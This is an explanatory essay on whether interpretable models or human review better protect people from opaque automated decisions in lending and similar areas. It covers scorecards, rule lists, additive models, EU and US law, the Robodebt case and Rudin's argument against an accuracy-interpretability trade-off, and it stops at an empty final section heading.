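# Interpretable models or human review as the safeguard for automated decisions

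## Two ways to protect people from opaque automated decisions

Lenders, employers, benefit offices and border agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Many of these systems derive their rules from past cases, and the rules can be so complicated that not even the developers can explain why a person got a particular result. There are two main proposals for protecting people from this. One allows only models simple enough for a person to see the reason for each decision. The other allows more complicated models but requires a person to review their output.

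### One refused loan

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank's file on her records her income, existing debts, years at her address, and payments missed in the last two years. Each of these facts is a *feature*. Files like hers make up *tabular data*, which, unlike photographs or free text, fits in a table with one row for each person and one column for each feature. The bank's *model* is a rule that turns a row of features into an output, here an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. In *training*, a computer adjusted the rule until its estimates fitted the records of past borrowers. The developers then tested it on records they had kept back. The bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above a *threshold* it has chosen.

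Ana's file wrongly lists a missed payment by another customer with a similar name, and the bank turns her down.

Suppose first that the bank may use only an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produced a given output. The bank's model is a table of points. Ana scored 571, the pass mark is 580, and the missed payment lowered her score by 40 points. This is a *per-decision reason*, a statement of which facts about this person produced this outcome, and how. Ana reads it and tells the bank that she never missed a payment. The bank corrects the record, her score rises to 611, and she gets the loan.

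Now suppose the bank uses a *deep model*, a neural network with many layers, each of which recombines the numbers it receives from the layer before. The model puts Ana's risk of default at 14%, and the threshold is 10%. The bank has all the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted), but reading them would not show what the missed payment contributed. A loan officer therefore reviews the case before the refusal goes out. She has no indication of which entry to check, but if she has time to go through the payment history and telephone Ana, she may find the mistake. She can then correct it and run the model again, which works as well with a deep model as with a table of points.

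The line between the two kinds of model is unclear in places. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin offers no all-purpose definition of interpretability, but says an interpretable model is usually one whose form its designers have constrained, tightly or lightly. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), a legal analysis, lists four properties that make a model easier to follow: the output changes steadily as an input changes, it always moves in the same direction, it does not jump, and there are few inputs to keep in mind. Its minimum test is whether a person can work through in her head how the model would turn inputs into outputs, which is possible with a short table of points but not with a deep model.

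Secrecy is a separate problem. If a bank kept its table of points confidential, Ana would know as little as if it used a deep neural network. Disclosing the table would fix that, but disclosure doesn't help when even the people who can inspect a model can't understand it.

### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

The bank could truthfully tell Ana that it weighs income, debts and payment history, and that payment history counts most. She would then know how the system works in general, but not why it refused her. Selbst and Barocas call this a logic-based account, as opposed to an outcome-based one, which gives the facts that mattered to one result.

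American credit law requires outcome-based explanations. A lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, refers instead to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which Selbst and Barocas interpreted in 2018 as requiring a description of the rules.

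In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) tied that phrase much more closely to the individual case. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how much different data would have changed the result, but giving her the algorithm is not enough. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a German commentary published by datenschutz notizen, interprets the judgment as also ruling out abstract explanations, because the information has to relate to the person's own case.

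An applicant who has all the rules of a simple model and her own file can work out her result, but she cannot reconstruct the rules from one refusal. Even a correct list of reasons may be of little help. Selbst and Barocas give two examples from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor. In Taylor's hypothetical scoring system with eight features, an applicant who falls one point short could find all eight listed as principal reasons, since a small improvement in any of them would have reversed the refusal. Taylor also described a real system from around 1980 that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 for about a year and a half to about three and a half years. Applicants had to stay seven and a half years to get back to 39 points.

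Anyone can follow that table, but following it does not explain why it has that shape. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex to follow, from "nonintuitive" ones, which people can follow but cannot make sense of. A rule that allows only interpretable models excludes the inscrutable ones, but it does not ensure that the reasons people can then see are good ones.

### Three uses of a reason

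The most basic use of a per-decision reason is to correct wrong data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that somebody who deals with a loan officer can point out an error in her credit file, while an applicant in an automated process may have no such opportunity. To correct an error, Ana needs to know which entries counted against her, but she has little need to know their exact weight.

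Contesting the outcome takes more. The data may be right but the bank may have applied its own rule wrongly, or Ana may have missed a payment during a month in hospital. The Austrian judgment ties the right to an explanation to this use. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the customer needs the explanation to express her point of view and contest the decision. It is less clear how much explanation is enough. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose telling people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have led to a different result. Selbst and Barocas note that proponents of this approach concede that a person who wants to contest a decision will probably also need to understand the logic behind it.

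Reasons also let outsiders hold decision-makers accountable. When Congress wrote the American notice rule in the 1970s, a Senate committee argued that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. Selbst and Barocas doubt this. The rule catches a lender who would have to lie about its real grounds, but a refused applicant cannot tell from her own letter how often the lender refuses other people of her race or sex. Somebody has to look at many decisions together, or at the lender's rules for making them, to detect such a pattern.

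(The American rule has a further aim, which is to teach refused applicants how to do better next time. That is useful to them, but it takes the decision as given.)

A common reply is that human decision-makers are black boxes too. That is true, and it is why institutions ask them for reasons. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that conventional decision systems require reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Nobody expects a loan officer to report her own thinking exactly, but the bank can make her write down grounds that somebody else can check.

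### Why a reviewer can stand in for a reason

A human reviewer can partly replace a stated reason in all three of its uses. The loan officer can notice the wrong entry without being told where it is, she can listen to Ana, and she is an identifiable person behind a decision that would otherwise seem, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put it, to be made by no one.

The other attraction of human review is legal. Many laws restrict only the *solely automated decision*, a decision with legal or similarly significant effect that an organization takes without meaningful human involvement. The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Hamburg institute iff, in *Automated credit advice* (2026), treats as a prohibition with exceptions and safeguards. If a person takes a real part in each decision, the restriction no longer applies, and the bank can keep its deep model without anyone having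 to produce a simpler one. The bank also has a motive to keep the review cheap. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan remark that organizations are reluctant to add procedural protections to automated systems because these reduce the savings expected from automation.

Whether human review protects anyone depends on what the reviewer does. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, rejects the belief that a decision is not automated as long as a human supervises it. Its argument is about practice and does not claim to interpret the law. By the time a recommendation reaches an official, the system has already determined which data matter and what to infer from them. If the official then accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The tendency to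 accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called *automation bias*, and some researchers call the resulting arrangement "quasi-automation".

The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. When staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says the organization should treat the system as if it operated on its own. Substitution therefore requires *genuine review*, meaning review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. Laws often call this "meaningful" involvement.

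Substitution also fails where the law has a broader trigger. The EU's new consumer credit rules, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), cover any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing" of personal data. They apply from 20 November 2026 (Legal 500, *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)*, 2026). Even if Ana's bank put an officer on every file, it would still owe her a clear explanation of the assessment (including the logic of the automated part), a chance to state her view, and a review if she asks for one. The provision on creditworthiness contains no *model-class restriction*, meaning a rule that only certain kinds of model may make the assessment. A bank with a deep model must therefore find a way to supply both the explanation and the review.

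### Review before the decision and review on appeal

The loan officer in Ana's story stepped in before the refusal went out. The EDPS considers this the stage where oversight can matter most, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect and does harm. The consumer credit directive instead provides for a review that the applicant requests. Where applicable, the lender must tell a refused applicant that it relied on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

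Review before the decision can cover every case, including those of applicants who would never complain, but the reviewer usually has only the file and the model's output, and hundreds more files may be waiting. A reviewer who handles appeals has fewer cases, and the applicants have a motive to bring new facts. However, she never hears from people who did not know they could appeal or saw no point in it. Nobody appeals when the bank approves a loan it should have refused, so appeals can correct only wrongful refusals.

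Human review before a decision and human review on appeal also differ in legal effect. Genuine review beforehand means the decision was never solely automated, while review on appeal is a remedy for a first refusal that may have been entirely automated.

An appeal also depends more on the reason given for the individual decision. Ana has to decide whether to appeal and what to argue. If the letter mentions a missed payment, she knows what to say. Without a reason, she can only ask the bank to look again.

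### The case for each safeguard

The first argument for allowing only interpretable models is that they always come with a *faithful explanation*, one that matches what the model actually computed, because the explanation is the calculation itself. A deep model needs a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces afterwards and which may not be faithful. With an interpretable model, the applicant, the bank, a regulator and a court can all check the same points table and arrive at the same total. A reason is also available for every applicant, however busy the staff are. If Rudin is right that simple models often match complex ones on well-prepared tabular data, the restriction sacrifices little accuracy.

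Supporters of deep models with human review can answer that accuracy also protects people. Selbst and Barocas attribute much of machine learning's power to its ability to find subtle relationships that people overlook or cannot recognize, and limiting a model's complexity may exclude some of them. Even small gains in accuracy can matter. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a child protection agency that screens reports of possible abuse, where better predictions may mean fewer children go into foster care. In lending, a better model would approve more people who will repay and spare others loans they cannot repay.

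A reviewer can also consider facts that the software has no field for. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for state-provided care that asked whether the person had any foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. An interpretable model would have used the same answer, though every step would have been easy to follow. A reviewer with discretion over the outcome could have corrected it.

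That last argument, though, supports human review of any model, simple or deep. The claim specific to keeping deep models is that they make enough fewer errors than simple ones, and that reviewers catch enough of the remaining errors, to make up for not giving applicants a reason for the decision.

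## How an interpretable model gives the reason for each decision

The developers of an interpretable model choose its form before training, for example a short table of points or a handful of if-then rules. The computer then searches for the version that best fits past cases, usually with a penalty for length. In Rudin's formulation, it minimizes the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the model's size, where λ is a number the developers set. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds another rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Many older methods do not search for the best balance of error and size, and Rudin complains that they might use 200 conditions where 5 would have been just as accurate.

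The form determines what the reason for a decision looks like and how much it helps someone who wants to contest the result.

### Points-based scorecards

A scorecard, like the one at Ana's bank, is a table of whole-number points that the user adds up. People drew up such cards long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate their chances on parole, and the Apgar score for newborn babies dates from 1952. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents software that learns a scorecard from data.

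One of their cards, which the software learned from the records of breast biopsy patients, has five lines. A lesion with an irregular shape gets 4 points, a spiky margin 2, and a patient aged 60 or over 3. An oval shape takes off 2 points and a sharply bounded margin takes off 5. A second table converts the total into a risk of cancer. A woman of 65 whose lesion has an irregular shape and a sharply bounded margin scores 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, which means a risk of 50.0%. This sum is the reason for the result, and her doctor can see from it that the shape raised her score most. If a second radiologist decides that the shape is not irregular, the total drops to −2 and the risk to 22.8%.

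The computer selects both the facts and the points. This is hard because simply rounding exact weights can discard all the facts with small weights, which may matter a good deal together. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on become 5, 6, 0, 0, 0. FasterRisk first looks for accurate models with only a few facts, and collects others that are nearly as accurate but use different facts. It then multiplies the weights by various constants before rounding them one at a time.

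The result is a collection of cards, and the user's choice of card affects the reasons people get. A second card from the same biopsy data has no line for an oval shape and adds 1 point for patients aged 45 or over. It ranks new patients by risk about as well as the first card. A woman of 50 with an oval, sharply bounded lesion has a risk of 6.0% on the first card, partly because of the oval shape. Her risk on the second card is 9.7%, which doesn't depend on the oval shape and is slightly higher because of her age. Each explanation is faithful to its own model. A refused loan applicant could likewise get different reasons from two equally good scorecards.

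### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that fits the case determines the output. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced one from Florida criminal records to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
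2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A man of 22 with five prior offences fits neither of the first two rules, so rule 3 applies, and the reason is that he has more than three priors. Someone who gets a "no" has a less informative reason, which is that none of the other rules fitted.

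The rule that applied is enough to produce the result, but the result may stay the same even if that rule should not have applied. Suppose a man of 19 has five prior offences. Rule 1 gives a "yes" because of his age and sex. If his lawyer shows that he is really 30, rule 3 still gives a "yes" because of his prior offences. The lawyer has to read the later rules before she decides what to contest, which takes a few seconds with a list this short.

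Trying every possible list would take far too long. CORELS, the algorithm that Angelino and colleagues developed, builds lists one rule at a time. For each partial list, it calculates a combined total of errors and length penalty that no list starting that way can beat. If the best complete list so far already has a lower total, the algorithm discards the partial list and every list that starts with it. It ends with a proof that no other list made from the same candidate rules would do better on the training data. On the datasets Angelino and colleagues tried, it usually found the best list within seconds and completed the proof within about ten minutes. Because of the proof, developers know that if the list still predicts badly, a better search would not help and they need different data or a different form of model.

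### Sparse decision trees

In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, until the path ends at a *leaf*, which holds the output. A sparse tree has few leaves. For example, the first question in a loan tree might be whether the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years. If she has, the next question is whether she uses more than 60% of her card limit, and the lender refuses her if she does. If she has not missed a payment, the next question is whether her debts exceed a year's income.

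The reason for a refusal is the path through the tree that led to it, for instance a missed payment together with card use above 60%. The two conditions are not ranked, because both were necessary to reach that leaf. In this tree, card use matters only for people who have missed a payment. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An ordinary scorecard cannot represent an interaction, because it gives everyone with high card use the same points for it.

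Older programs such as CART, from 1984, choose the best first question, then the best question for each answer, and never go back to correct a bad choice. Rudin and colleagues compare CART with GOSDT, a newer program that searches for the best balance between errors and number of leaves. On a small standard dataset, CART's tree had 16 leaves, which made its explanations longer, and classified 69% of the test cases correctly, while GOSDT's had 9 leaves and classified 73% correctly. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), which introduced GOSDT, reports that the program easily handles tens of thousands of cases but works best when the number of features is small or medium.

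A decision tree can be too large to read as a whole and still give a short reason for each decision. Ten yes-or-no questions can lead to any of 1,024 leaves. A loan applicant could check her ten answers in a few minutes, but a regulator who wanted to know the lender's general policy would have to read all 1,024 paths.

### Additive models and a worked refusal

In a *generalized additive model*, each feature makes its own contribution to the output, and the model adds the contributions up:

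g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

For a loan, y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of default. β₀ is the starting value, x₁ to xₚ are the features, and each f is a curve that turns one feature into a contribution. The *link function* g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5.

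In the simplest version every curve is a straight line, and each contribution is a weight times the feature. Suppose a lender uses this model:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 × (missed payment) + 1.5 × (share of card limit used) + 0.5 × (account under two years old)

"Missed payment" and "account under two years old" are 1 if true and 0 if not. The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is 0.5 or more. Tomas, another invented applicant, has missed a payment, uses 0.9 of his card limit and opened his account last year. His log-odds are −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.35 + 0.5 = 0.65. His probability of default is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−0.65)) ≈ 0.66, so the lender refuses him.

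To rank the reasons, the lender sorts the contributions:

| Reason | Contribution to log-odds | Probability of default if this contribution were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 0.9 of card limit | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Missed payment | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Account under two years old | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.54 |

Tomas can use the same formula to see what would have changed the result. With card use of 0.3, its contribution falls to 0.45, the log-odds to −0.25 and the probability to 0.44, so the lender approves the loan. Any card use below about 0.47 would be enough for approval. Showing that the missed payment was a mistake would also be enough by itself, but an older account would not, because the probability would still be 0.54.

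The ranking of reasons depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The table compares Tomas with somebody who has zero card use, no missed payment and an older account. The lender could instead compare him with its average applicant. Suppose average card use is 0.5, one applicant in five has missed a payment, and two in five have new accounts. His card use then adds 1.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.60 more than average, the missed payment 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the new account 0.30. The missed payment is now narrowly the main reason, although the model and the probability haven't changed. A lender that reports ranked reasons should therefore also state the comparison it used.

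The what-if calculation also shows only what the model would have produced for different inputs, so it can mislead if treated as advice. Angelino and colleagues warn that their own rule lists predict outcomes but do not describe causes. Tomas might get below 0.47 by moving his card debt somewhere the lender doesn't look, which would make him no more likely to repay. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for the British Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, lists this kind of gaming among the problems with revealing how a model works. Rudin answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that improving a credit score ought to require becoming a better risk. That seems right as a goal, but it depends on the lender having features that measure creditworthiness directly.

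A straight line is often too crude to describe how a feature affects risk. For example, risk may hardly change until card use reaches half the limit and then rise steeply. An *explainable boosting machine* learns a curve for each feature from the data. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the computer takes one feature and uses a very small decision tree to correct some of the model's remaining error. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through the whole set many times. Each correction is so small that the order of the features makes little difference.

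After training, each curve works as a lookup table. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) explains that the model looks up one contribution for each feature, adds them, and converts the sum into a prediction, which is the same procedure as for Tomas. The user can sort the contributions to see which mattered most. Anyone can also plot a curve to see how the model treats the whole range of a feature. Winnie Taylor's example of points for time at an address would appear as a dip in the plot. Developers who think a dip makes no sense can require the curve to only rise or only fall.

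A scorecard is an additive model whose curves consist of only a few steps, each with a whole-number height.

### Concept bottleneck models for images

The forms of model described so far need features that mean something by themselves, such as age or income, but a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself. *Concept bottleneck models* handle images in two stages. First, a deep neural network estimates which human concepts from a list are present in the image. The second stage then calculates the output from those estimates. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), detectors estimate the probability that a skin lesion has features such as streaks, and a separate model uses those estimates to calculate the probability of melanoma.

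Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 36,369 knee X-ray records, each with a grade for the severity of arthritis and radiologists' ratings of ten clinical signs, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They trained a network so that ten of its internal values matched these ratings. A radiologist can read the ten estimates for a new X-ray, change one she thinks is wrong, and see the resulting grade. She can then give a reason such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing estimates with the true ratings. Correcting two signs reduced the typical error in the predicted grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

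But the reason covers only part of the calculation. A radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur, but not what in the image led it to that finding. In the knee model, even the second stage, which predicts from the concepts, was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum there, which would have been easy to read, but correcting the concepts then helped less, for reasons they could not explain. A concept bottleneck model is therefore at best partially interpretable, because it is a deep model with a readable layer near the end.

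The estimates also may not mean what their labels suggest. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post hoc methods to trace concepts back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. This is not conclusive, because post hoc methods have reliability problems of their own. One possible cause is *leakage*, in which the number for "bone spur" comes to carry other information that helps predict the final grade. This can happen if training also rewards the network for getting that grade right. Moreau (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguishes leakage of information about the final task from leakage about other concepts, and argues that either makes the explanation unfaithful.

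Some developers allow leakage on purpose because a list of concepts seldom covers everything relevant in an image. They add a separate channel for the rest, which improves accuracy. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a person who corrects a concept in such a model can make its prediction worse. They found more of this harm where the list was less complete.

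Correcting only some of the concepts can make a model's prediction worse, and in practice people will correct only some, since a model may have hundreds. Suppose the correct grade is the sum of two signs, bone spurs and narrowing, each with a true value of 1. The network estimates 0 for bone spurs and 2 for narrowing, so the errors cancel and the grade of 2 is right. A radiologist who corrects only the bone spurs raises the grade to 3. Verghese and colleagues substantially reduced such harm by penalizing, during training, any correction that increased the error. A developer who wants to offer concepts as reasons would need to test whether correcting them one at a time helps.

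### When the form stops being readable

An additive model with 300 terms has the same form as the one used to refuse Tomas, but nobody could work through it in their head. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The lender can still report the largest contributions, but this may leave out most of the explanation. If the top three together add 1.5 to the log-odds and 150 others add 0.02 each, the small ones add 3.0 in total, twice as much as the reasons in the letter.

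Models that need more entries are also more likely to be given wrong data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries.

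A shorter model is not always clearer, though. Rudin and colleagues report an argument that people resist very simple accounts of complex matters. They suggest that a lender might use several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for past defaults, and combine the results. An applicant could then look first at the part that counted most against her. This only works if the combining step is simple too.

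Interactions can make a model unreadable with far fewer terms. Suppose the lender adds 1.0 × (missed payment) × (share of card limit used) to its formula, because missed payments are more worrying in people who are close to their limit. For Tomas, this term adds 0.9. Counting it towards the missed payment makes that his main reason, at 1.7 against 1.35 for card use, while counting it towards card use makes card use the main reason, at 2.25 against 0.8. The formula doesn't determine which is correct, so the honest choice is to report the combination as a separate reason.

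Explainable boosting machines can include pairs of features, and a user can view each pair as a heat map. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, so the software keeps only the most important ones. The models can also include combinations of three features, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the software leaves these out of its pictures of the whole model. Users who rely on the pictures would miss part of what determines the output.

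When features are correlated, even short formulas that make almost the same predictions can give different reasons for a decision. Suppose the lender records card use for this month and for last month, and for most people the two are nearly the same. A weight of 1.5 on this month alone gives almost the same predictions as 0.75 on each. If Tomas was at 0.9 in both months, card use contributes 1.35 in the first version and is his main reason. In the second version each month contributes 0.675, and the missed payment becomes the main reason. Small chance differences in the data may determine which version training produces. According to Nori and colleagues, explainable boosting machines go through the features in turn partly to reduce this problem. The lender must still decide whether two related entries count as one reason or two.

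What-if statements can also mislead, because they change one feature and keep the others fixed. If Tomas paid off his card with a loan from another bank, his card use would fall but his other debts would rise, and a model that included both might still refuse him.

Finally, developers often build new features out of the original data. "Change in card use over six months, divided by income" is hard to picture, but someone wrote the formula and can explain it. A score from another company's deep model is harder to explain. If the lender's card has a line reading "external score below 550: minus 60 points", Tomas can see why he lost 60 points but not why his external score is 540. Because the lender's own model is still simple, a rule that allows only interpretable models would achieve little here unless it also covered the models that produce the inputs.

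### What a readable rule does not guarantee

Burgess's parole scores were easy to read, but they counted it against a man if he was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Rudin and colleagues accept that people may distrust a model once they see how it works, and regard this as part of the benefit. A reader who knows the field may notice a bad rule, as doctors did when an additive model for pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of low risk. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly argues that experts may be unable to justify the explanations that explainable boosting machines give. It proposes training the full model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if accuracy suffers.

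The rule alone is often not enough to judge by. Selbst and Barocas argue that people also need to know how the developers arrived at it, so developers should document their process, including the alternatives they considered and the constraints they worked under. Someone with authority must still act on what the documents show.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme reclaimed welfare payments using a rule that was easy to understand and needed no machine learning. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. If this was more than they had reported while on benefits, and they could not disprove it, which often required payslips from years earlier, the system calculated a debt.

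A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, with no earnings. Her annual income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would demand money back. She could check every step and find the arithmetic correct, but the system was wrong to use the average, because under Australian law her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

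In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income like this was inconsistent with the legislation.

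## How much accuracy is lost by excluding deep models

A rule that allows only interpretable models can cause wrong decisions about people whom a deep model would have judged correctly. Many engineers assume that such errors are common. DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrated this assumption in a call for proposals with a chart showing that models lose accuracy as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart's axes had no units and that it was not based on data.

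### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns tabular data whose features already mean something, such as income or number of past arrests. She says that simple methods usually do about as well as complicated ones on such data, once the developers have prepared it properly. The complicated methods include deep networks, *random forests* (which average many decision trees) and *boosted trees* (many small trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones). The simple methods include *logistic regression*, the kind of weighted sum that Tomas's lender used. Rudin wrote that after years of work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

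Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the simple models Breiman had in mind were probably straight-line formulas and trees from CART, his own program. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, and an additive model can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. Rudin therefore accepts that the simplest models often lose accuracy, and claims only that slightly richer ones usually don't.

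She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because all participants use the same fixed data.

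Rudin's main policy proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. A deep model that performed better would therefore remain legal.

### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin does not argue that the world is simple. Her explanation is that a dataset seldom singles out one best model. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

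R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the class of models being considered, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the user will tolerate. If f* gets 27% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the *Rashomon set* contains every model in F that gets at most 28% wrong. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F that belongs to this set. If 20,000 out of a million possible trees qualify, the ratio is 2%.

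A large Rashomon set is likely to include a simple model. Models can be represented as points on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together, and the Rashomon set as a region of that map. Suppose there is a simple model within 5 km of every point. If a circle of 5 km radius fits inside the region, the region must contain a simple model, because there is one within 5 km of the circle's centre. If four such circles fit without overlapping, the region contains at least four simple models.

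The argument depends on every complex model having a simple one close to it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider this reasonable for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. It is less plausible when the answer depends on thousands of inputs at once. The argument also shows only that a simple model exists, and finding it can take a hard search like those CORELS and GOSDT perform.

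The size of the set is difficult to measure directly, but it is easy to compare the accuracy of several very different algorithms. If they reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, Semenova and colleagues suggest that the set may be large and that searching for an interpretable model may be worth the effort. They also fitted trees or polynomials of increasing complexity to 52 public datasets. On all 52, the training error first fell and then stayed roughly flat, so beyond some point extra complexity barely reduced it.

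A simple model that has to imitate a particular deep model, however, will generally get some cases wrong, because the only right answer for each case is the deep model's output. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off in explaining a black box after the fact, even on data where a simple model could have replaced it from the start.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one of them loses her job. Statisticians call such differences *noise*. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise is a main reason Rashomon sets are large for data about people.

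Suppose model A would misjudge 10% of borrowers and model B 15% if the files fully determined who repays. If chance then reverses the outcome for a share ρ of borrowers, a model with error e has an error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ = 0.2, A's error becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 26% and B's becomes 29%, so A's lead shrinks from five points to three. The lead is also harder to detect, because the variance of a yes-or-no error is e(1 − e), which for A rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a test on 500 borrowers, the typical sampling error in A's measured error rate rises from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

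Noise also leads developers to choose simpler models. A complex model can fit accidents in its training data, such as who happened to lose a job, and then does badly on records the developers kept back. When they notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and found that the usual testing procedure chose shallower trees as the noise increased. They also showed on 19 datasets that a larger share of the models in a simpler class is close to the best, and proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions. Some of those good models may be even simpler.

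The argument gets weaker as the number of records grows. Semenova and colleagues use a formula for the gap between training error and true error, and both of its terms shrink as records are added. A lender with ten million past loans can therefore learn finer patterns than a court with 7,000 old cases without mistaking chance variation for a real pattern. The amount of noise also depends on which features the lender records. Job loss looks random in a credit file but less so in a year of bank transactions, which might contain patterns that a short scorecard cannot capture.

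### The evidence from reoffending

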